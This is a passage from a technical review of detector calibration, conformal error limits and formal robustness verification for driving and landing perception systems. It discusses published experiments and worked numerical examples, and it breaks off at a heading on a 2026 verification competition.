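For their own comparison, Kuzucu and colleagues removed the IoU limit from LaECE. In this version, LaECE₀, a calibrated score equals the average IoU between the box and the real object, and a box that touches nothing counts as 0. They measured accuracy with the localisation-recall-precision (LRP) error, which rises with false alarms, misses and badly placed boxes:

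LRP = (FP + FN + Σ(1 − IoU)) / (FP + FN + TP), where the sum runs over the true positives

They split the labelled validation images of COCO into two halves of 2,500 images, one for fitting and one for testing, and did the same with Cityscapes (250 images each). For each class, they first discarded detections scoring below a threshold, so that thousands of near-zero scores would not dominate the fit. They then fitted the correction and set a new operating threshold for the corrected scores. They chose both thresholds to minimise LRP on the fitting half.

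The table gives Deformable DETR's calibration errors in per cent. In each row, the column for training methods gives the best result among the training methods tested. The corrupted images have the same 15 kinds of disturbance that Oksuz and colleagues used.

| Test images and measure | No correction | Best training method | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, D-ECE | 12.8 | 8.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
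| COCO, LaECE₀ | 12.7 | 11.6 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| COCO corrupted, LaECE₀ | 14.6 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Obj45K, LaECE₀ | 16.4 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes, LaECE₀ | 20.3 | 16.8 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Cityscapes corrupted, LaECE₀ | 21.4 | 23.0 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| Cityscapes with fog, LaECE₀ | 18.5 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

On ordinary test images, post-hoc correction clearly outperformed the alternatives. It also worked for other detector designs, with isotonic regression reducing LaECE₀ on COCO from 10.6–34.4% to 6.7–8.9% across 14 detectors. The shift term in Platt scaling, which temperature scaling lacks, was important. On Cityscapes, Platt scaling had an LaECE₀ of 9.6%, against 12.7% for the best temperature scaling. Correction worked less well on LVIS, which has about a thousand classes, many of them rare. Isotonic regression reduced Mask R-CNN's LaECE₀ there only from 25.2% to 17.1%.

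A correction helps only with the kind of accuracy engineers fit it to. On COCO, Platt scaling fitted to precision had a D-ECE of 0.9%, but its LaECE was 16.3%, worse than the 13.2% without correction.

In this comparison, training methods had not yet beaten a careful correction, though they still might. An engineer can also combine the two. *Query2Uncertainty* later found that correction also did better in 3D detection. On a camera-based detector, Cal-DETR had a D-ECE of 9.3% and another training method had 9.6%, compared with 8.6% for the plain network and 3.0% with isotonic regression for each class.

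### What a correction cannot recover

Correcting the scores in these experiments hardly changed the detectors' accuracy. The LRP of Deformable DETR on COCO was 57.3% before isotonic regression and 57.2% after it. Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors in the test, still found only 77.3% of the objects after correction, with a precision of 89.9%.

A correction only changes the scores of existing detections, which is why Küppers and colleagues calibrated to precision in 2020 and not to recall. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detection in unfamiliar conditions, express the point as a formula. If x is the image, b the candidate boxes and y the final output, then:

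P(y | x) = ∫ P(y | b, x) · P(b | x) db

Rescaling changes only the factor P(y | b, x). If fog hides the features that would have produced a box around a pedestrian, so that P(b | x) is close to zero there, no change to P(y | b, x) can recover the detection.

Lowering the threshold can also recover some misses. Suppose that 120 of the 207 missed pedestrians in the example had a candidate box with a score near 0.2, which the threshold removed, and the other 87 had none. A lower threshold would recover the 120 but add false alarms. Platt scaling and isotonic regression do not improve this trade-off, because they never reverse the order of two detections of the same class. Any threshold on the corrected scores therefore keeps the same detections as some threshold on the raw ones. A size-dependent correction can change the order, and so accept more of the distant pedestrians and fewer of the near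 ones, but it also cannot recover the 87 pedestrians who had no candidate box.

A correction can create misses if engineers forget to adjust the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the example car would keep most detections in the top bin. Histogram binning gives all 600 detections in that bin a score of 0.88, so the same threshold would discard them all, including 528 real pedestrians.

### When a correction carries over to new conditions

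Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, proved exactly when calibration survives a covariate shift, a change in which images occur but not in how likely each class is for a given image. Calibration carries over if and only if, for every score s, the inputs with that score have the same average class probability in both conditions:

E_old[P(Y | X) | S = s] = E_new[P(Y | X) | S = s]

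New images therefore don't necessarily spoil the calibration, but a change in the mix of easy and hard cases behind each score can. In the example, detections scored 0.95 are correct 88% of the time because five in six have large boxes. On a long, straight road where half of them have small boxes, precision at that score falls to 78%, although the detector is as good as before at each distance. A correction to 0.88 is then 10 points too high. A size-dependent correction would still be right because it treats the two groups separately, but it would fail in fog if fog lowered the precision within each group.

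The experiments of Kuzucu and colleagues show both outcomes. In simulated fog, isotonic regression fitted on clear Cityscapes images nearly halved the calibration error. On Obj45K, a set of everyday photographs from a different collection, it made LaECE₀ slightly worse than no correction, though the average gap between each score and its IoU still fell from 35.8% to 33.3%. The fog was added to Cityscapes test images, so the streets, the camera and the labelling rules stayed the same, whereas all of these changed for Obj45K. A car that drives into real fog in an unfamiliar city faces both kinds of change, so the fog result is probably too favourable. Even in the simulated fog, the LRP rose from about 57% to 69%, so the detector made many more errors while its scores remained fairly accurate.

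For 3D detectors, *Query2Uncertainty* cites heavy rain and snow as motivation, but its main results are averages over ten kinds of corrupted camera and lidar data at three strengths, so they do not show how any one kind of weather affects the scores. The D-ECE of the camera-based detector rose from 8.6% on normal data to 13.0% on corrupted data. A single isotonic correction shared by all classes had little effect, with D-ECE rising from 7.5% to 12.0%. With a separate correction for each class, it rose from 3.0% to 7.4%. For the lidar-based detector, D-ECE on corrupted data was 22.5% without correction, 15.7% with a shared isotonic correction and 7.1% with class-specific ones. The paper concludes that post-hoc methods end up close to the uncorrected detector in such conditions, but its figures support this only for the shared corrections on the camera-based detector. The class-specific corrections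 worked much less well on corrupted data than on normal data, but they still gave a much lower D-ECE than no correction.

### A study in which the error stayed low

Mahin, Das and colleagues seem to contradict these findings in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026). They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them, without fitting any correction, on real images of fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset. The ECE of the three YOLO detectors stayed between 0.012 and 0.021 in all conditions. For YOLOv8n, the smallest, it was 0.016 in clear weather and 0.014 at night. But YOLOv8n's recall for buses fell from 0.49 to 0.09 at night, when it found only 5 of the 57 buses. Its mean average precision fell by 57.5%.

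Both can be true because the ECE leaves out the 52 missed buses, as D-ECE left out the missed objects in the noise and blur tests by Conde and colleagues. The low ECE may be accurate for the detections it covers. If scores fall in the dark as fast as precision does, calibration stays good while more objects drop below the threshold. This would fit the results of Taylor and colleagues, whose daytime threshold led to many more misses at night.

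Ignored misses do not explain everything, though. Mahin and colleagues used the same formula for Faster R-CNN and DETR, and their ECE was high and rose further, from 0.20 to 0.28 in rain for Faster R-CNN and from 0.44 to 0.58 at night for DETR. There are at least two other possible explanations for the difference between the designs.

One possible explanation is the number of weak detections included in the ECE calculation. The paper gives no score cut-off. If 4,000 detections with a score of 0.01 joined the 1,000 in the example, and 1% of them were correct, the ECE would drop from 0.062 to 0.012, about the level reported for YOLO. Faster R-CNN and DETR may have returned fewer such detections. The other possible explanation is training. All five networks used the same optimiser and learning rate, and DETR reached a mean average precision of only 0.28 in clear weather, against 0.68 for YOLO11m.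 Kuzucu and colleagues had shown how much a poor training schedule can inflate D-ECE. The study is therefore good evidence that detectors trained in daylight miss many more vehicles at night, but weak evidence that YOLO scores are trustworthy at night. Results at a stated operating threshold would help to determine whether those scores can be trusted.

### Detectors that search for words

Open-vocabulary detectors look for whatever a user describes in words. They convert the description and each image region into lists of numbers and compute the score from the similarity between the lists. Soon and Hsieh (2026) show in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* that this similarity also depends on the object's size and the query's wording.

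When the wording was held constant, the mean score of the detector GroundingDINO was 0.18 for small objects, 0.32 for medium ones and 0.52 for large ones. Two other detectors showed the same tendency. Soon and Hsieh attribute it to noise, because a region's numbers are an average over its pixels, and an average over few pixels is less reliable, which lowers the expected similarity. Clutter and low resolution may also contribute, since Soon and Hsieh did not separate these effects. Wording mattered as much as size. For the same large objects, the mean score fell from 0.40 with the specific name, such as "a dog", to 0.19 with "an object".

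A single threshold therefore treats small objects unfairly. To find half of the objects, the threshold had to be 0.48 for large ones and 0.13 for small ones. Soon and Hsieh raise the scores of smaller objects with a temperature for each size group g:

corrected score = s^(1/T_g)

They calculate the temperature without labels, by comparing the spread of the logarithms of the scores in each group with the spread among large objects. The temperature for small objects is 1.28, which raises a score of 0.10 to 0.17. The ECE for small objects fell from 0.102 to 0.047. In 79 cases with both small and large objects, the ten highest-ranked detections included 42% of the small objects present, up from 35%. However, average precision over the whole ranking fell from 0.500 to 0.476 because more false alarms also moved up.

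The method assumes that the difference in spread comes from the bias, not from a real difference in reliability. It also corrects in the opposite direction from the pedestrian example, where small boxes scored too high, so a size correction from one detector may be harmful in another. For an open-vocabulary detector, the tested configuration has to include the exact wording of the query.

### Recalibrating without new labels

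Labelling images from every new condition is expensive, so several methods are designed to avoid it. An older approach, importance weighting, gives more weight to labelled images that resemble the new ones. If fog makes up 1% of the old images and half of the new ones, each foggy image gets a weight of 50, and the result depends mostly on a handful of images. Dong and colleagues cite this instability as the main reason to seek an alternative.

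Dong and colleagues' method uses unlabelled images from the new conditions during training. A second output of the network estimates the class probabilities. The method groups old and new images by confidence and adds a penalty when the average estimate in a group differs between the two, which pushes the network towards the condition in their theorem. In a test with images of digits, they trained on two datasets and applied the network to a third, photographs of house numbers. For a small network, the ECE was 61.9% without correction, 61.3% with temperature scaling and 21.5% with the new method. Calibration with labels from the new dataset reduced it to 1.0%. The method assumes that the relationship between image and class stays the same, and it depends on the second output, which learned that relationship only from the old images. They tested the method on image classification, not on detectors.

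*Query2Uncertainty* needs no images from the new conditions at all. In DETR-style detectors, each detection comes from a list of 256 numbers inside the network. The method learns how these lists are distributed for correct detections in the training data and then calculates how typical a new one is. If d measures how far it lies above or below the average, the temperature becomes:

T(d) = T · (1 + γ · tanh(k·d))

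The factor k comes from the fit, and γ limits the change so that an extreme value cannot distort the score too much. The correction is based on the assumption that scores are less reliable when features are unfamiliar. On corrupted camera data, it improved only slightly on ordinary class-specific isotonic regression, reducing D-ECE from 7.4% to 7.2%. The improvement was larger with training and calibration in Boston and testing in Singapore, where D-ECE fell from 5.1% to 3.6%, compared with 10.1% without correction.

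Chakraborty and colleagues let the temperature depend on rank instead. They set T = a·(1 − q) + b, where q is the share of calibration images with a score no higher than the new image's. Low-ranking predictions therefore get a higher temperature. They expect this to work under shifts that change the size of the scores but roughly preserve their order, and in their tests on image classification it kept the ECE lower than rival methods did as the shift grew. But the ranks still come from the old calibration images, so if fog lowers all scores, it also lowers the ranks and raises the temperatures.

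### A procedure for fitting and checking

None of these methods replaces labelled images from the conditions in which the car will drive. An engineer who has to deliver accurate scores could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the labelled data into three parts by whole drives, for training the network, fitting the correction and testing it. Neighbouring images of the same pedestrian must not end up in different parts. The fitting and test drives should cover the intended operational design domain, and the detections should come from the final network with its final post-processing.
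2. Decide whether the score should stand for precision at a fixed IoU limit or for the IoU itself. Drop the near-zero scores before fitting.
3. Start with Platt scaling for each class, since it has only two parameters and needs little data. For classes with thousands of detections, try isotonic regression too, and keep it only if it does better on the test drives.
4. Choose the operating threshold again on the corrected scores, using the fitting drives. Report the miss rate on the test drives before and after the correction.
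5. Compare score and precision separately for near and distant pedestrians, for the middle and edges of the image, and for day, night and each kind of weather. If sizes or positions differ by more than the margin of error, add them to the logistic correction and repeat the test.
6. Label a sample from each new city, season or camera before relying on the old correction. Around a precision of 0.88, about 160 independent detections give a 95% margin of ±0.05. Refit if the gap is clearly larger than the safety case allows, and after any change to the network, the post-processing or the wording of a query.

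The same sample should include every pedestrian the detector missed. Refitting will not lower the miss rate, so if it has risen, the engineer has to improve the detector or exclude those conditions from the operational design domain.

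## Setting error limits with conformal prediction

Even with accurate confidence scores, an engineer must set the score threshold, decide how much room the planner should leave around each box, and tell the assessor how often the result is wrong. Conformal prediction uses held-out labelled data to set the threshold and margins so that the average error rate stays below a limit chosen in advance. It works with any trained network, without retraining. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts how Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed the theory over several decades.

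### From held-out examples to a limit

The usual version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Compute a nonconformity score for each one, a number that grows as the prediction fits the truth less well.
3. Choose an error limit α, sort the scores, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up and counted from the smallest. Call it q.
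4. For a new case, report every answer whose nonconformity score would be at most q.

For classes, the nonconformity score can be one minus the confidence score of the true class. With 99 held-out examples and an error limit of 10%, q is the 90th smallest nonconformity score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If q is 0.7, the system reports every class with a confidence score of at least 0.3. For a detection with scores of 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.35 for cyclist and 0.10 for background, it reports "pedestrian or cyclist", and the planner has to account for both. For boxes, the nonconformity score can be the number of pixels by which the predicted box would have to grow on every side to contain the true box. The software then extends every new box by q pixels on each side.

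The guarantee is:

P(the reported set contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds if the held-out examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. In the example, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the network, although a poor network will produce large sets.

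Stricter limits need more data. For an error limit of 1 in 1,000, the position in step 3 exceeds n unless there are at least 999 examples, and with exactly 999, q is the largest score. The guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets as well as over new cases, so the error rate with a particular held-out set can exceed the limit. With 999 examples, if they are independent and no two scores are equal, the probability that the actual error rate exceeds 1 in 500 is 0.998⁹⁹⁹, or about 14%.

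### Limits on the share of missed objects

Split conformal prediction counts each case as right or wrong. For an image with several pedestrians, a limit on the share the detector misses is often more useful. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the method to such measures in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on image i, for instance the share of objects missed, at a setting λ. A larger λ means more caution, such as a lower score threshold. If B is the largest possible loss, the method picks the smallest λ for which:

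(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new exchangeable image is then at most α. Adding B is equivalent to assuming that the new image has the maximum possible loss. With 99 held-out images, a limit of 10% and B = 1, the losses on those images can total at most 9.

The loss must never rise as λ grows. The share of missed objects normally meets this condition, because lowering the threshold only adds detections. The share of false alarms among the detections can violate it, because the next detection to pass the threshold may be right or wrong. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the engineer chooses.

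One remedy replaces each image's loss with the highest value it takes at any more cautious setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with averaging the losses before taking the highest value. Averaging first is less pessimistic, but its guarantee holds only as the amount of data grows without limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead proves that the guarantee holds whenever the chosen setting is stable, meaning roughly that adding or removing one example hardly affects it. For detectors, limits on false alarms remain much harder to obtain than limits on misses.

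### Missed, misplaced and misclassified objects

A detector can miss an object, misplace its box or get its class wrong. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) combines these errors into a single criterion, counting an object as safe only if a box of the correct class covers at least a specified fraction of it. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* sets separate limits for these errors in two stages.

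The first stage chooses the score threshold. Its stricter loss is 1 if the detector keeps fewer boxes than there are real objects in the image and 0 otherwise. Its milder loss is the number of missing boxes divided by the number of real objects. Neither loss depends on whether the boxes are near the objects, so the first stage also requires that the losses for position and class could meet its limit if the second stage used the largest margins and class sets available.

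The second stage matches every real object to the nearest remaining box and chooses a margin and a class threshold. For position, the engineer can pick one of three losses:

- Thresholded: 1 unless a chosen share of the objects lie entirely inside their enlarged boxes.
- Box-wise: the share of objects that do not lie entirely inside.
- Pixel-wise: the average share of an object's area left uncovered.

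The class loss is the share of objects whose true class is missing from the set reported for the matched box.

Both stages use the same held-out images, which would normally invalidate the proof because the threshold would fit those images better than a new image. The method avoids this by computing two thresholds. The car uses the more cautious one, calculated with the added B. The second stage uses the one calculated without B, which keeps the same number of boxes or fewer and so leads to larger margins. The expected value of the worse of the two losses, position or class, is then at most the sum of their limits.

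The paper tests this on 5,000 COCO images, half for calibration and half for testing, with error limits of 2% for the first stage and 5% each for position and class. The results for DETR depended heavily on how "nearest" was defined. In the table, stretch is the square root of the ratio of enlarged to original area, so 1.40 means sides about 40% longer. Each row uses the best combination of losses for that matching rule.

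| Rule for matching objects to boxes | Boxes per image | Stretch | Classes per box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised IoU | 26.4 | 29.1 | 46.8 |
| Smallest margin needed | 26.4 | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Highest score for the true class | 26.4 | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| Mixture of margin and class score | 26.4 | 1.40 | 8.7 |

The measured errors were at or very near their limits. But a COCO image contains about seven objects, so most of the 26 boxes were surplus, and nearly nine possible classes per box would be of little use to a planner. With a total limit of 20% instead of 10%, the mixed rule gave 24.0 boxes, a stretch of 1.04 and an average of 0.9 classes per box, which is below one because some sets were empty. The method limits misses and errors on real objects but not false alarms. Adding a precision loss generally did not work because the pessimistic version of that loss was too high even at its lowest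 value.

Taylor and colleagues repeated four of the experiments with YOLOv8x and found a probable fault in the published ones. In one configuration, the stretch was 1.24 instead of the published 4.54. The official code appears to misplace boxes when it processes images in batches, since the detector's average precision was 45.1 with single images and 10.7 with batches of eight. In a smaller test with batches of eight, the stretch rose to 4.70. If this explanation is right, the published error limits held despite the misplaced boxes because the calibration compensated with larger margins. An assessor who looks only at the achieved error rate would miss such a fault. In the same configuration, the class sets contained an average of 67 of the 80 classes in both versions.

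Class sets can be much smaller on road images with few classes. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, set a 1% error limit for class predictions on KITTI, a driving dataset. One method, which adds classes in order of their scores until the total passes a calibrated threshold, produced sets averaging 3.5 classes. A variant that penalises long sets averaged 1.8. Both methods' sets contained the true class more than 99.8% of the time, but the classifier alone was already over 99% accurate.

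Ries and colleagues then gave each class its own box margin and applied the largest margin among the classes in the predicted set. With an error limit of 10% for each of the four box coordinates, the theoretical guarantee is only that about 60% of real boxes will lie entirely inside the predicted ones. In the tests, 77% did. When the margin grew with the network's estimate of its uncertainty, 76% lay inside and the boxes fitted better, with an average IoU of 77% instead of 68%. These figures cover detected objects only. They did not try the combined method on two harder road datasets, where they expected larger class sets and therefore excessive margins.

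### Railway signals

Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, looked for the light signals that a train driver has to read. They annotated 3,414 images from videos of 41 French railway lines and applied a 10% error limit in two ways. The first covers only signals that the detector has found, and requires 90% of them to lie entirely inside their enlarged boxes. The second covers whole images, including missed signals, and limits the average share of signals not fully covered. The table shows the results, with margins in pixels.

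| Detector | Found signals fully covered | Stretch | Signals per image not fully covered | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDet | 92% | 1.53 | 10% | 3.22 |
| DETR, fine-tuned | 95% | 1.61 | 12% | 3.36 |
| YOLOv5m, fine-tuned | 94% | 1.33 | 10% | 13.06 |
| DETR, not fine-tuned | 99% | 1.81 | limit unattainable | – |
| YOLOv5m, not fine-tuned | 93% | 1.35 | limit unattainable | – |

Fine-tuned YOLOv5m needed the smallest margins for the signals it found because it returned few, precise boxes. When missed signals also counted as errors, its boxes had to be about thirteen times as wide and high, so that a box around one signal would also cover others the detector had missed. Two detectors returned no boxes on too many images, which no margin can correct. A milder limit, on uncovered area instead of whole signals, reduced DiffusionDet's stretch from 3.22 to 1.56 but allowed boxes that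 cut off part of a signal.

The images probably make the task look easier than it is. Andéol and colleagues selected them by running a detector with a low threshold over the videos, so signals that the detector missed completely are likely to be under-represented.

### Runways seen from a landing aircraft

A camera-based landing system first draws a box around the runway, then crops the image to that box and locates the runway's corners to calculate the aircraft's position. The box must therefore contain the whole runway. In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) trained two YOLO detectors on 11,546 synthetic images from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches. The test set had 2,315 synthetic and real images, each with one labelled runway.

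With an error limit of 30%, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 73.9 to 77.1% of cases. The stretch was only 1.11 to 1.16, and the margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side. Before the enlargement, both detectors had a mean average precision above 96%, but this fell to about 1% when a box also had to contain the whole runway to count as correct. Enlarging the boxes raised the stricter figure to 53 to 57%.

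A system that cuts off part of the runway in about one image in four is far from fit for landing. The small margins at this error limit do not show how large the margins would be at a strict one. Zouzou and colleagues divided the limit equally among the four sides of the box. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 for the whole box, each side would get 1 in 4,000, which would require at least 3,999 examples. Scoring each box by its worst side, as in the railway study, would require at least 999.

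### An average can hide the night-time cases

Suppose 90% of the pedestrians in the calibration data appear by day and 10% at night. A detector that misses 5% of the daytime pedestrians and 55% of the nighttime ones has an average miss rate of 10%, so it meets a 10% limit while missing most pedestrians at night. Averaging over images can hide misses in a similar way. If an image shows ten cars and one pedestrian, missing the pedestrian gives a loss of only 1/11.

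Engineers can calibrate each group separately. The limit then holds on average within every group, but each group needs enough data. Four kinds of weather, day and night, and three distance ranges make 24 groups, which would require 23,976 examples for a limit of 1 in 1,000. The car must also determine which group each detection belongs to. Box size is available for every detection, but weather needs a separate sensor or classifier. The true class is unknown, so Ries and colleagues use the class set to determine the margin.

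Splitting the groups further cannot guarantee an error limit for each individual image without assumptions about how the data are distributed. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* cites proofs of this. An assessor therefore has to decide which groups matter for safety and ask for an error limit on each.

### Images from the same drive

The 40 images of one pedestrian in the braking example are neither independent of each other nor exchangeable with images of other pedestrians. If an engineer splits them randomly between calibration and testing, the test results look better than they would on a new drive.

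Treating each recorded sequence as a single example avoids much of this problem but discards most of the data. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, calculated the consequences for lidar detectors. They wanted wrong detections to make up at most 1% of an image's accepted detections on average, and set an uncertainty threshold above which the system rejects a detection. Their method, Learn then Test, guarantees with 95% probability that the threshold meets this limit, which accounts for the risk that the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance.

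Even if no sequence contains a wrong detection, choosing the threshold takes 299 independent sequences, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. Testing the threshold afterwards takes another 368. The validation split of KITTI has 45 drives and that of nuScenes has 150 scenes, so neither is large enough to confirm the limit. With conformal risk control, 150 scenes would be enough for a 1% limit if their losses added up to no more than 0.51, but only because its guarantee is weaker and applies to an average over possible calibration sets.

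Patel and Jung tested whether thresholds chosen in one condition also worked in another, and nearly all the conclusions changed depending on whether they counted single images or whole sequences. 168 of 240 tests gave a clear answer when they counted images, but only 5 did when they counted sequences, all at a much looser limit of 10%. Whole sequences may still depend on one another, since several nuScenes scenes can come from the same drive.

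### When the weather changes

Rain and fog break exchangeability in another way, because the new images do not come from the same mix as the calibration images. In the tests that counted single images, a threshold chosen in clear weather for a 10% limit let through 9% wrong detections in clear weather and 17% in rain. A common measure of how well the uncertainty separates right from wrong detections did not fall, so monitoring it would not have revealed the problem. There were only 24 rain scenes, and they also differed in location and traffic, so the result shows that transferring a threshold to new conditions can fail, but not that rain was the cause. Thresholds that met a 1% limit after a transfer kept at most 29% of the correct detections.

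Patel and Jung suggest using either a separate threshold for each condition or a common threshold that passes the test in every condition. The common threshold needs no weather sensor, but it rejects more correct detections in easy conditions.

Another response is importance weighting, described earlier for score correction. It restores the guarantee if the weights are exactly right, but in practice they are unstable estimates. A related approach gives less weight to calibration examples that seem far from the present case. Taylor and colleagues cite an experiment in which this reduced the miss rate on an artificial time series from 24.6% to 19.6%, against a limit of 20%. They also note that the theoretical bound includes the distance between the old and new distributions, which nobody knows in practice, so the weights are informed guesses.

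### A miss limit for each kind of weather

Taylor and colleagues chose separate thresholds instead. For each kind of weather they took the highest score threshold τ that satisfies:

(n / (n + 1)) · R(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ 0.2

Here n is the number of calibration images in that weather and R(τ) is the average share of objects missed per image. DAWN is a collection of traffic images with 187 to 256 usable images each for fog, rain, sand and snow. With a separate threshold for each condition, the detector missed 18.8 to 19.4% of objects on held-out images and produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all four conditions, it missed 25.1% in fog and exceeded the 20% limit there in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds also brought the miss rate at night on BDD100K back within the 20% limit, but with the many false alarms already described.

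The method guarantees that, on average, the detector misses at most 20% of the objects in a new image from the same kind of weather. This requires the new image and the calibration images for that weather to be exchangeable, so calibrating on light fog does not cover dense fog on the road. The car must also identify the weather, and the camera-based weather classifiers that the team tried could not reliably detect fog. Engineers also cannot make the limit arbitrarily strict, because between 11 and 18% of the objects had no matching detection even at a score of 0.001. No threshold could therefore achieve a miss rate of 5%.

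The same paper proposes a different rule that needs no weather label. The user states how many false alarms, λ, are worth accepting to avoid one miss. If a detection is real with probability p, keeping it costs 1 − p false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λp. The system should therefore keep it whenever:

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 10, the rule keeps every detection whose estimated probability p of being real is at least 9.1%. A second model, trained on 21,831 labelled road images, estimates p from the detector's internal outputs. In the fog images, 17% of the detections near that cut-off were real, so the model underestimated p and the rule discarded boxes it should have kept. The rule has no guaranteed limit on misses yet, but the team plans to add one by applying conformal risk control to λ in each kind of weather. This would again require exchangeable images and a known weather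 condition.

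## Proving that small image changes cannot alter the classification

Conformal prediction provides limits that hold on average over images. Formal verification proves a statement about every image in a set, but the set is usually very small. Most of this work responds to adversarial examples, which are images that a network misclassifies because of a small amount of added noise, typically invisible to people (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025, *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*).

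The standard property is local robustness. Let x be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, and let ε be the largest change allowed to any value. The perturbation set is:

B(x, ε) = {x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i}

The network is locally robust at x if it gives every image in this set the same top class. If y is the top class for x and N_c is the logit for class c, the margin has to stay above zero throughout the set:

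m(x′) = N_y(x′) − max N_c(x′) over all classes c other than y

A common choice for ε is 2/255, which lets each colour value of each pixel change independently by up to two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 of these values, so the set contains more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ distinct images, far too many to test individually.

### Exact methods

Most networks in this field alternate weighted sums with the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The function is a straight line on either side of zero. If each ReLU's input kept the same sign for all images in the set, finding the smallest margin would be an easy linear problem. The difficulty comes from unstable ReLUs, whose input can be positive for some images in the set and negative for others.

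*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) used Z3, a program that decides whether a list of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The search was guaranteed to find a misclassified image in the perturbation set if one existed. The networks tested included one that classifies 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

Integer programming gives each unstable ReLU a switch a. If the input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, the output r must satisfy:

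r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l·(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1

Setting a to 1 forces r = z, and setting it to 0 forces r = 0. A solver searches for the combination of image and switches with the smallest margin. With k unstable ReLUs, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of switches. Solvers can rule out many of them early, but the problem is NP-hard, and no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

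A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a counterexample. Exact methods are both sound and complete. Incomplete verifiers are faster but may return "unknown" for a network that is robust.

### Interval bounds and linear bounds

An incomplete verifier computes limits on what each layer can output. Interval bound propagation keeps a lowest and a highest value for every number in the network. For a layer z = Wx + b, it separates the positive weights W⁺ from the negative weights W⁻:

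lowest z = W⁺·x_low + W⁻·x_high + b

highest z = W⁺·x_high + W⁻·x_low + b

ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero. The method takes little more time than running the network twice, but it treats the numbers in a layer as independent.

A network with two inputs shows the cost. Both inputs are 0.5 and ε is 0.1, so x₁ and x₂ lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The margin is:

m = 0.3 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

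Each difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so each ReLU output lies between 0 and 0.2. Interval arithmetic subtracts both maximums, giving a lower bound of 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1, which is too low to prove that the classification stays the same. But the two outputs cannot both be 0.2, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ cannot both be positive.

Linear bounds preserve this connection. They enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines:

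α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l), for any α between 0 and 1

With l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, the upper line is 0.5·z + 0.1. Substituting it for both ReLUs gives:

m ≥ 0.3 − [0.5·(x₁ − x₂) + 0.1] − [0.5·(x₂ − x₁) + 0.1] = 0.1

The terms with x₁ and x₂ cancel. The result is the true minimum, and it proves that the class cannot change. The network is robust for every ε below 0.15, but interval bounds can prove this only for ε below 0.075.

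The widely used methods CROWN and DeepPoly work this way, substituting the lines layer by layer from the output back to the input. α-CROWN also adjusts the slope α of the lower line. Suppose another margin is 0.05 + ReLU(d) − d/2, with d between −0.2 and 0.2. A slope of 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.05, but a slope of 0.5 gives 0.05, which completes the proof. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), which applies these methods to wireless image transmission, ranks interval bounds as the fastest and loosest, and α-CROWN as slower but the tightest of the incomplete methods.

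### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. In the example, it could split the inputs into those with x₁ ≥ x₂ and those with x₁ ≤ x₂. In each half, one ReLU is zero and the other is at most 0.2, so even interval bounds give a minimum of 0.1. If a part remains undecided, the verifier splits it again.

The method is complete if it splits until no unstable ReLU remains. If ε were 0.2, the search would end with a counterexample such as x₁ = 0.7 and x₂ = 0.3, where the margin is −0.1. The number of parts can double with every split, so good bounds are important because they let the verifier resolve parts without splitting them further.

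### The 2026 competition

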